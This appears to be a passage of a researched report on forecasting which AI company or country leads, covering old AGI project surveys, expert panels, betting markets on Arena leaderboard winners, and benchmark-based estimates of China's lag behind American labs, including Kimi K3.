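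Six companies were in Arena's top tier in March 2026. Two of them, OpenAI and Google (through DeepMind), were on both lists. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist in 2020. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI and DeepSeek followed in 2023. Alibaba existed but was not among the 72, which included its Chinese rivals Baidu and Tencent.

A forecaster working from the 2020 list would therefore have needed to give a lot of probability to organisations that did not yet exist, roughly half if one leaderboard's top tier is a guide. Tracking where people went might have been more useful than tracking organisations, since Anthropic's founders came from a project on the list and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had helped to start the same project.

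Size was a helpful clue. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed a project as large if it had about 50 or more full-time staff, and they named the four largest as DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Only two of all 72 projects are in the 2026 top tier, DeepMind and OpenAI, so someone who picked the four largest in 2020 would have included both. The other two were Henry Markram's brain simulation projects. Approach made the difference among the large projects, and nobody could have inferred it from staff numbers. Fitzgerald and colleagues had said that size might be a misleading guide to a project's ability to build AGI, and that they had no good way to assess ability directly.

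Most of the remaining projects were small, and 12 of the 45 on the 2017 list were inactive by 2020. Several university projects stopped when their leaders retired or took other jobs, and Microsoft bought and dissolved Maluuba, a Canadian company. Among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 42% had favoured cognitive architectures. Two long-running American ones, Soar and ACT-R, were still active in 2020, but neither has produced a leading system. Backing from a rich company did not guarantee success either, since Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent all had projects on the list and none of them was in the 2026 top tier.

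The lists had a more serious gap than the missing small firms. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) unless the people running them said they were trying to build AGI. They did so because there were far too many such projects to describe one by one, and they also noted that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. But they collected their data between June and September 2020, just as OpenAI was making GPT-3 available, and the rule screened out much of the work that would produce the next leaders. Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors had worked, is not among the 72 projects.

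Declaring an aim to build AGI was a weak signal. In their 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they counted these separately.

When the researchers went back over 2017 with new methods, they found that at least 70 projects had been active that year. Their original search, though thorough, had found 45, less than two-thirds of the total. Six of the missed projects had no public presence at the time. Most of the missed projects were small, and leaving them out would not have hurt a forecast, but a well-funded laboratory can also work out of public view for a while.

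### Recent panels on labs and countries

An anonymous survey at an AI industry conference in San Francisco in November 2025 included a clearer question: which company's model would be first on Arena's web-development board at the end of 2026. The question passes the clairvoyance test because it names a measure and a date. More than 300 people answered the survey, most of them founders of AI companies, with investors the next largest group. Heath, in *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race*, lists the answers in order: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen.

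The result is not due until 31 December 2026, but leaderboards so far have not favoured the insiders' first choice. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) had Anthropic first on 9 January, 30 points ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Arena board of 19 June, and the next best model among those that were good value was from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, took first place. Neither Chinese company was in the insiders' top five, but their second choice has done well. Heath gives only the order of the answers, which is not enough to calculate a Brier score.

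The insiders seem to have picked the company with the best reputation at the time. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), OpenAI "looked unstoppable" until the autumn of 2025, then Google became the laboratory to beat, and by spring Anthropic had taken over. But when asked about investing, more of these insiders wanted to own shares in Anthropic than in OpenAI, and OpenAI came second among the start-ups they would bet against. This suggests less confidence in OpenAI than their forecast implied, though it does not prove that they privately rated Anthropic's models higher, because they may have thought OpenAI's shares were too expensive.

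Surveys about countries have used much vaguer questions. In *Welcome to 2036*, Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in late 2025. 47% expected the United States to be the leading power in technological innovation in 2036 and 44% expected China, a difference of about 13 people. About half the respondents were American citizens, and those from poorer countries rated China's future power higher than the others did, so a different mix of respondents could easily have reversed the order.

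The near-tie also doesn't show what chance people gave each country, since the 47% who picked the United States might each have been nearly certain or barely decided. And technological innovation covers far more than AI. The countries are less evenly matched in AI, where every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked how many actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses from the spring of 2026, mostly from CFR's own members. Respondents moved a slider between two or three actors and dozens. Of these respondents, 46% were on the side of two or three and 54% were on the side of dozens. Only 10% were near the middle.

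In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal infer that the experts disagree because one camp expects bigger models to continue to be better, which would keep costs high and leaders few, while the other expects a breakthrough to make frontier models small and cheap. If they are right, much of the disagreement about who will lead is a disagreement about approach. Answers also varied with age. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 or over, the largest age group, expected a few leaders, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Among respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57% expected frontier AI to have only a few leaders, the opposite of the majority view among all respondents.

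## Forecasts that were scored: annual reports and betting markets

The forecasts in the newest expert surveys about countries are for 2035 or 2036, so nobody can grade them yet. Each annual State of AI Report ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the following edition includes their grades. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if partials earn half credit.

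These rates are hard to judge. The forecasts carry no probabilities, so they can't have a Brier score. The team behind them says most concern unlikely events, which would make 48% impressive, but nobody recorded how likely each event looked at the time. The team also grades its own forecasts. It publishes a reason for every verdict and says it never edits a forecast's wording. But its scorecard shows that the team broadened a 2023 forecast about AI companies and chip firms to "acquires or builds" in the 2024 edition and counted it as a hit.

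### Forecasts that named a company or country

None of the 69 forecasts predicts which company will have the best model. The closest are 11 forecasts, from the full list in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), that could come true only if a named company, or a laboratory in a named country, made an advance or held a position. About a dozen others mention a company only as an example, a party to a deal or a rival to beat.

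| Year made | Forecast for the next twelve months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A laboratory in China makes a significant breakthrough | Hit |
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough at the video game StarCraft | Hit |
| 2019 | Google has a breakthrough in quantum hardware, and at least five start-ups form as a result | Partial |
| 2020 | DeepMind has a major breakthrough in biology "beyond AlphaFold" | Hit |
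| 2020 | Facebook has a major breakthrough in augmented and virtual reality | Miss |
| 2021 | Anthropic becomes a "third pole" of research on general AI | Miss |
| 2021 | DeepMind has a major breakthrough in the physical sciences | Hit |
| 2022 | DeepMind trains a model ten times the size of its general-purpose agent Gato | Miss |
| 2024 | Nvidia's challengers make no real dent in its position | Hit |
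| 2024 | Apple's research speeds up personal AI that runs on the device | Miss |
| 2025 | A Chinese laboratory overtakes the American ones on a major leaderboard | Hit |

If the partial counts as half a hit, this comes to 59%, almost the same as for the whole set. But every hit that named a company was about DeepMind or Nvidia, which were already leaders when the forecasts were made. Of the forecasts about Google, Facebook, Anthropic and Apple, one was a partial and three were misses.

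Some of the hits were also easy to achieve. DeepMind's StarCraft program clearly succeeded, beating one of the world's strongest players 5–0, but the evidence for the Chinese breakthrough of 2018 was a win in a video-recognition contest and a very fast training run. DeepMind's advance "beyond AlphaFold" was AlphaFold 2, a great achievement but the next version of the same system. Its breakthrough in the physical sciences was three papers in mathematics and materials science. A laboratory that publishes as much as DeepMind will satisfy a forecast of "a major breakthrough" in most years. The 2025 hit for China rests on Kimi K3's lead on a single leaderboard.

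The team attributes its misses to three habits: being too early, underrating investors' enthusiasm, and picking "the right trend and the wrong protagonist". Its main example of the last is Apple. Personal AI did begin to run on phones, and Apple shipped some of it, but Apple's own research did little to drive the trend. Under the grading rules, a forecast that gets the trend right but the actor wrong earns a partial, so the team graded its Apple forecast more harshly than the rules required. Andrej Karpathy made the same mistake in 2018, when he saw that computing power would decide the race and backed Tesla.

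The diagnosis fits only one of the four misses in the table. Facebook had no major result in the field, so there was hardly a trend for the forecast to get right. DeepMind was a sensible choice of laboratory, but it never disclosed a model of the kind predicted. Anthropic was the right choice, but the forecast was too early. It predicted work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo within twelve months, and the 2022 verdict was "Not yet". Four years later, Anthropic won eight monthly betting markets in a row on which company had the best model.

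The team accepts that a one-year deadline puts early forecasts at a disadvantage and thinks it should. That is right for scoring, because without a deadline almost any forecast would eventually come true. Still, the Anthropic forecast is the only one of the 69 that named a future leader, and it counts as a failure. In 2024 the team predicted, without naming a developer, that an open alternative would beat OpenAI's o1 model on tests of reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 did. If the team had needed to name one, the obvious choice that autumn would have been Meta.

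### The leader in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a race between AI companies. They made up the leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, and it is also racing a Chinese company, DeepCent.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that the race among the top American companies was closer than forecast, with a lead of zero to two months, below the low end of the original range. The group's forecast of a leading company's revenue was much more accurate. Annualised revenue reached $18 billion in the scenario and about $20 billion at OpenAI, which the group used for comparison.

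Because OpenBrain is fictional, the scenario predicted how far ahead the leader would be but not which real company would lead. The group did not name the real leader when it graded the scenario either, and a reader objected in the comments that this made the grade hard to check. The reader doubted that any company was still in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas. With a gap of two months or less, one delayed release could change the order. The group graded only the gap among American companies, not the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent.

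Forecasting tournaments seldom include questions about who is ahead. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the 421 participants forecast test scores, risk levels and revenue. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed a contest on Metaculus, a site that pools people's forecasts. The contest had 111 questions, covering test scores, computing power, numbers of papers and economic indicators. The pooled forecasts only narrowly beat chance. They underestimated progress on tests and overestimated growth in computing power and papers. The questions that came closest to comparing companies were about the stock-market value of a few of them.

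### How the monthly markets work

Two betting sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, run monthly markets on which company is ahead in AI. On Polymarket, a "Yes" share for a company pays $1 if that company has the best AI model at the end of the month and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. A trader who thinks that probability is too high can buy a "No" share for about 30 cents.

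"Best" means first on Arena's text leaderboard. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces the rules for October 2025. Polymarket checked the leaderboard at noon New York time on the last day of the month, with style control (Arena's adjustment for the length and formatting of answers) switched off. The company with the highest-scoring model won. Ties went to the company first in alphabetical order, so Google would have beaten xAI. The market listed twelve companies, ten blank places for newcomers and an "Other" option. By December 2026, Polymarket was ranking models by Arena rank, then by unrounded score, and using alphabetical order only to break any remaining ties.

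Kalshi's contracts name a single model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and Kalshi checks the board two hours earlier. A trader can therefore be right about the company and still lose. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) lists the results on both sites since August 2025. In July, September and October 2026, none of the models on Kalshi's list came first, so every contract paid nothing. This happened in three of the fifteen months, which supports giving "something else" its own probability.

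Over those fifteen months people traded about $202 million on Polymarket's versions, ranging from $2.9 million in September 2025 to $36.3 million that December. These totals overstate how much of the trading helped forecast the leader. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* shows that the most heavily traded company in the December market was Microsoft, with $8.7 million, although its price of a tenth of a cent implied almost no chance of winning. Someone who buys "No" on Microsoft at 99.9 cents earns a small, nearly certain return, and the purchase adds very little information about Google or OpenAI.

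Early prices also rest on much less money. In mid-June 2026, traders had put about $107,000 into the July market, which ended with $8.2 million. Asterisk (2026) examined thousands of markets on the two sites and found that, among those that had run for at least 90 days, markets with more trading were more accurate. It found no significant relationship among shorter ones.

### What traders expected in 2025

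According to Mousterou (2025), Polymarket's traders on 3 January 2025 gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of being first at the end of the month, ChatGPT 13%, and all the companies without their own contract 2% between them. Mousterou thought that traders were following past results and favouring the American giants, and that the future leaders were probably in that last group, among Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen. DeepSeek shook the stock market later in January. But only Google and Anthropic won any of the fifteen monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026, so on this measure the traders have so far been right to doubt the Chinese companies.

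The markets did worse over a longer period. In November 2024 Kalshi opened a market on which model would be best at the end of 2025, also judged by Arena's ranking. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* describes broad agreement at the start that ChatGPT would win. In March 2025, around the release of xAI's Grok 3, Grok became the favourite for two weeks, at 35%. Google won the market.

If the March market is scored on four outcomes (xAI, Google, OpenAI and everyone else), equal odds on each would have earned a Brier score of 0.188, where lower is better. Traders put xAI's Grok at 35% and Google somewhere below that, so their score can't have been better than about 0.148. If Google stood at 25%, their score was about 0.19, no better than equal odds. Traders seem to have treated the newest strong release as a guide to the end of the year, but Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place before March was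 over.

The August 2025 market swung within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Just beforehand, Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* reported that traders put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%, amid speculation that insiders had made some large purchases from new accounts. Many traders also expected the new model to take first place. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the prices that some of the most successful traders paid. One bought "No" at 26.8 cents, when OpenAI's implied chance was about 73%, and another bought it at 97.8 cents, when the implied chance was about 2%. Buyers of "Yes" paid between 16 and 52 cents.

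The list does not date these trades, but the highest price fits the days before the launch and the lowest fits the period after people had begun voting on GPT-5. Google won the market, still with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* puts the amount traded at $7.5 million. When traders were most confident in OpenAI, their Brier score was at least 0.27, clearly worse than equal odds would have scored. They correctly expected GPT-5 to appear soon but misjudged its effect on the ranking, and someone who had kept picking the leader from March would have beaten them.

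### Traders against a simple rule

There are enough market prices for 2026 to compare traders' forecasts with the rule that today's leader will stay ahead. Three sources, all titled *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, give prices for the June market. Polyguana's (2026) has prices from 106 days before the market closed, Polymarket's from mid-May, and Accrue's from early June. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of July?* gives prices for the July market. For October, the Taiwanese news report *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) gives the prices on the 13th of the month.

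The scores below use four outcomes: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and everyone else. The rule gives 100% to whichever company won at the end of the previous month.

| Market closed | Date of prices | Anthropic | Google | Winner | Traders' Brier score | Rule's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Mid-March | 46% | 29% | Anthropic | 0.102 | 0 |
| 30 June | Mid-May | 70% | 21% | Anthropic | 0.035 | 0 |
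| 30 June | Early June | 80% | 15% | Anthropic | 0.016 | 0 |
| 31 July | Mid-June | 84% | 8% | Anthropic | 0.009 | 0 |
| 31 October | 13 October | 23% | 70% | Google | 0.037 | 0.5 |

The traders' favourite won in all five markets. Traders had an average score of 0.040 and the rule 0.100, where lower is better, but the rule was perfect until October, so the traders' advantage comes entirely from that month's market. Even that advantage is doubtful, because the rule was still picking Anthropic on 13 October on the basis of its September win. If Google had already overtaken Anthropic on the leaderboard by then, as Google's price of 70% suggests, a rule based on that day's ranking would have been right all five times and beaten the traders.

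Three of the five rows also concern the same market, and they mostly show traders growing surer as the deadline approached. In mid-March, traders gave Anthropic less than a 50% chance of being first at the end of June, although it was already leading. Their caution was reasonable, given the rule's record over longer periods. The monthly results allow a test of the rule on its own. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won every month from February to September, and Google won again in October.

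| How far ahead | Times the leader was right | Rule's Brier score | Equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 12 of 14 | 0.071 | 0.188 |
| Three months | 8 of 12 | 0.167 | 0.188 |
| Six months | 2 of 9 | 0.389 | 0.188 |

The rule is very good over one month. At three months it is barely better than giving four outcomes equal odds, and at six months it is about twice as bad.

The six-month result exaggerates how unstable the lead is, since it comes from only two changes of leader. Two changes in 14 months is a monthly risk of 14%. If that risk were constant and independent from month to month, a leader would keep first place for six months running about 40% of the time. The result also depends on the starting date. If Google held first place from April to July 2025, four more comparisons would favour the rule, and its record would be 6 out of 13. Both rates are still too low for anyone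 to bet on the leader with confidence half a year ahead.

The leading companies kept their places from month to month partly because the same models kept winning. Gemini 2.5 Pro won from August to October 2025, and versions of Claude Opus 4.6 won from February to June 2026. A company usually loses the lead because a rival has released a new model, so a trader looking more than a month or two ahead is largely betting on release dates.

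### What the price leaves out

Asterisk's article is scathing about these markets. Its author, who set up Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, couldn't imagine anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation learning much from them. The main objections are that some questions cover too short a period and that Arena counts votes instead of scoring performance on tasks. FutureSearch sells AI-made forecasts and so competes with the betting sites, but the markets' rules support much of the criticism.

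A company can win only with a model that is on the leaderboard. Anthropic won the 30 June 2026 market with Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months old. It had announced a newer model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, but suspended it three days later because of American export controls and did not restore it until 1 July. A model that a company uses only internally would not count either, so a trader can be perfectly calibrated about the leaderboard without knowing which laboratory has the most capable system.

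The choice of leaderboard matters too. Kalshi also runs a market on which company will be first for coding on LiveBench, a set of regularly rewritten test questions, at the end of 2026. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes the market on 27 August. Fable 5 was first with 85.99, two points ahead of OpenAI's best model, and Google's best was sixteenth. Traders priced Anthropic at nearly 60 cents, but a panel of eight gave it only a 35% chance and OpenAI 36.7%. Seven of the eight said a new OpenAI model specialised in coding was most likely to change the ranking, so much of the disagreement was again about a release.

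The panel also gave a 9.5% chance to companies that Kalshi did not list. A model from one of them, Abacus.AI, was fifth, less than four points behind the leader. If such a company wins, a trader who bought "Yes" on all nine listed companies will lose everything. The result will be known on 31 December.

A monthly market can't measure a lasting lead, because it records the leaderboard ranking at a single moment. Kalshi and Polymarket check the leaderboard two hours apart, so a change in between could give them different winners. Predicting who will be ahead for a year would require many such results, or a question about the share of the year each company spends in first place.

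### Google's return

On 24 November 2026, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of winning the November market and Anthropic 1.45%. Google's three newest models held the top three places on the text leaderboard, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523, so a rival had to pass all three within six days to win. A probability this high so close to the deadline mostly reflects the current ranking.

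Traders' forecasts for the whole year are a better test of their foresight. Around the end of 2025, when Google held first place, The Deep View reported that traders favoured Google for 2026. By the summer Anthropic was winning every month, and *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*, from the gambling site OnlineCasinoReports, described traders as overwhelmingly behind Anthropic. Each time, the favourite was the company already in front. If Google is still first at the end of December, people who bought Anthropic at its summer price will lose, and those who backed Google a year earlier and kept their bets through eight straight defeats will have been right.

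## Who leads now, and why the measurements disagree

Arena's text leaderboard determines the outcome of most of the betting markets, but it is only one of several broad measures of which laboratory has the best models. As of late 2026, American companies lead on all the main measures, though the top company varies by measure. Estimates of China's lag range from a few weeks to nine months.

### The standings

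Arena (2026) describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". On 22 November, the leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes comparing pairs of answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs models through ten tests and publishes a weighted average out of 100. Multi-step office and business tasks make up 30% of the score, general tasks 30%, coding 20% and scientific reasoning 20%.

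Epoch AI's capability index combines many benchmarks without hand-chosen weights. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the method, called item response theory, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Every model has a capability *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steeper slope, a small difference in capability changes the score more. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so a model can get a rating without taking every test, and a test that every leading model passes has little effect on their order. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 (August 2025) fixed at 150.

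| Company | Arena text board, 22 November | Artificial Analysis index, September | Epoch index, models released by 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,527 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 10th place (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 156.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Meta | 1,512 (Muse Wonder) | 48 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 155.1 (Muse Spark) |
| Anthropic | 1,507 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 160 (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | Not in the top 15 | 53 (GPT-6 Astra) | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
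| Chinese companies | Not in the top 15 | Not in the top 6 | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) |

The Arena scores are about ten points lower than those in the November betting market, probably because that market uses scores without Arena's adjustment for length and formatting.

Some of the disagreement only reflects when companies release their models. Google had planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but Fortune (2026) reported in early September that it still wasn't out. By the end of October, Google was first on Arena again. Anyone who concluded from Google's September rank that its laboratory was weak would have been misled by a late release, as Google's critics were after ChatGPT came out.

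OpenAI's position is harder to explain by dates. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra entered its index in second place on 17 November, yet five days later no OpenAI model was in Arena's top 15 for text. Arena's voters may not like the way OpenAI's models chat, or the newest models may not have been on the text board, because Arena adds models to each board separately. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records, for example, that GPT-6 Astra joined the search board on 13 October. In either case, the text board is weak evidence that OpenAI has fallen behind.

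Anthropic's scores suggest that the text board has almost stopped registering progress. In November, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer and more expensive model, had 1,502. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 was already nearly five points ahead of Opus 4.6, a lead equal to about four months of progress at the usual pace. Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 probably both handle everyday requests so well that voters choose between them on style.

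Tests with right answers also stop distinguishing between the best models once they become too easy. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis rated it about level with OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as Willison noted at the time. Artificial Analysis then revised its index twice, partly to include harder tests. On the new version, Astra scored 53 and Sol 47. On one of the new tests, which sets long command-line tasks, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. A later listing, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same model 57, so scores from different dates can't be compared directly.

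The September tie between Anthropic and OpenAI also depends on the firm's choices. Fable 5.1 was better at one set of knowledge-work tasks and at scientific coding, and Astra was better at command-line work and business software, so a small change in the weights would separate them. The scoring rule for a single test can also change the order. On the business-software test, xAI's Grok 4.6 came second when unfinished tasks earned partial credit, but Fable 5.1 came second in the share of tasks finished completely. Astra came first under both rules.

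Epoch AI publishes an uncertainty range with each score. For three models released between February and April 2026, the ranges are 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 154.4 to 164.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 153.1 to 164.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. These ranges mostly overlap. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, since the same errors may affect all of their scores, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

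Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are at or near the front, and none leads on every measure. Meta has recovered from its disappointing Llama 4 and is close behind.

### What a 2.7% gap means

In March 2026 the best American model on Arena's text leaderboard had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one had 1,464. Stanford HAI reported the difference as 2.7% and concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

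The lead is meaningful as 39 points but not as a percentage, because in an Elo-type rating the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference *d* between their scores. That chance is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). With *d* = 39, voters would choose the American model over the Chinese one 55.6% of the time, leaving out ties.

Stanford's 2.7% gap is 39 points divided by 1,464, a score that depends on where Arena chose to start its scale. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but the higher-rated model would still have a 56% chance of winning a comparison.

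By Stanford's figures, most of the American lead over Chinese models in 2023 had disappeared by February 2025, but the lead then grew slightly. That month DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind the best American model, so by the same formula voters would have preferred the American model only 51% of the time. By March 2026 this had risen to 56%. The gap has changed little since. In late November 2026 the best Chinese model was between 34 and 46 points behind Google's leading model, so voters would prefer Google's 55% to 57% of the time.

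A 56% preference is a small lead in which chatbot people like. It may miss a large difference on difficult work, because most people do not ask a chatbot for a research proof or a way into a protected network.

Other percentages in the news use different scales. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates by Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, of 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent", also the lowest on record. Combining these with Stanford's figure would suggest that China's deficit more than tripled between March and May and then shrank by two-thirds, which did not happen on Arena. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes a less precise but less misleading description by Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins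 University, who called the gap "narrow and fragile".

Percentages make more sense as shares of tasks solved, but the gap then depends on which tasks people choose. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi was 1.3 percentage points ahead on one mathematics contest, half a point behind on a broad test of knowledge, and 33.5 points behind on a set of computer-security challenges. An average of these gaps could fall anywhere between the first and the last, depending on the weights.

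### Turning scores into months

Analysts often prefer to measure the gap in months, from when the leader reached a level of capability to when the follower reached it. This avoids the arbitrary scale but requires other choices.

CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American systems in spring 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. CAISI runs its own tests, some of them private, and uses a method like Epoch's to combine the results. On its scale for computer-security skills, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, the same arithmetic as Elo but with a task in place of an opponent. CAISI can then compare a Chinese model's score with the trend line of American models.

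DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind. A company chooses which tests to publish, so its own estimate is likely to be more favorable than an outsider's. But DeepSeek did not claim to have caught up, and the nearest ends of the two ranges are only two months apart.

Epoch AI estimates that China has trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. It also measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones, an average of four months since January 2026. People easily confuse the two figures because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the figures cover different models and periods.

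Converting between points and months is also imprecise. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between open and closed models in 2026 would equal nearly seven months, not four. The best score jumps when companies release models, so a conversion based on the average rate can be off by several months.

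Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the past two years as in the two years before. A country that stayed seven months behind over those four years would therefore have fallen further behind in capability.

The measured lead also depends on whether we count backwards or forwards. The usual backward estimate is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward estimate is the number of months until the follower reaches the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. The forward estimate is a forecast, so nobody can measure it yet.

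Finally, the gap depends on when it is measured. A follower looks closest to the leader just after releasing a model, then appears to fall a day further behind with each day until its next release. Much of the alarm in the United States about China catching up has come in the first days after a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest and outsiders have had little time to test the model.

### Kimi K3

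The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It is a good test of these methods because many people measured it in its first weeks and got very different results.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best American models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding on Arena | 1,679 (first) | 1,631 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third | Within three points ahead |
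| Epoch index | 155.5 (preliminary) | 160 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% |
| Software flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |

The coding result was a first for China. Front-end coding means building the part of a website that people see, and voters preferred K3's pages to those of every other model. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports a win "by a wide margin". The margin was 48 points, which gives K3 a 57% chance of beating the runner-up in a vote. It is nine points larger than the 39-point American lead that Stanford had described as effectively closed.

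The last two rows of the table come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' testing institutes. In the first test, the institutes gave models known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asked for working attacks. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but it never gained full control of the target. The second test was to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

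The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability rather than willingness. The network had no defenders, and K3's overall rating for computer security is less certain than the others because it rests on a single benchmark. Even so, a difference of 0 against 20 out of 41 is too large to explain by bad luck.

Axios reported the release under the headline "China just erased America's AI lead", relying mainly on the coding result and on a text ranking in which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main model until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes his estimate that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". Moonshot made a more modest claim, writing that K3's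 overall performance still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fedasiuk's estimate fits one index fairly well. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 found the American models that scored just above and just below K3 and counted the time since each release, which gave a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same calculation with a preliminary score on Epoch's index gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to each country's models gave 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 on Epoch's. Changing the index affected the estimate more than changing the method did.

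The indexes differ because they test different things. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and K3 was good at both. Epoch's index includes the difficult mathematics on which K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older. The Artificial Analysis index is probably the better guide for a company choosing a model to build web pages. Epoch's is better for judging whether China can match the most advanced American systems in every area, though it is still rough. The preliminary estimate ranged from 153.9 to 158.2, a 4.3-point spread equal to nearly four months of progress.

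More cautious readers reached similar numbers without the index. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi put the gap at no less than four months, most likely six, and wrote that K3 was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. This is a strong argument against Axios's headline, because if K3 was about as good as the trend predicted, it was evidence that China was continuing to improve and gave little reason to think the race had changed overnight. Fewer months separated the countries than before, but thezvi added that "the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each one.

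The most defensible estimate is that Chinese models were four to six months behind the leading models in July 2026. This agrees with the broadest index and allows for a model that was first at one skill and far behind at others. The time Chinese models would need to match the best model of that date was probably longer. Based on scaling01's trend lines, they would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after the company announced it, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months.

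American companies soon released stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the mathematics test where K3 scored 39%, and 100% on the browser-attack test where K3 scored 32%. These are OpenAI's own results, and the testing conditions may differ from those for K3. Both scores are also at or near the maximum, so neither test can show how much better a later model is.

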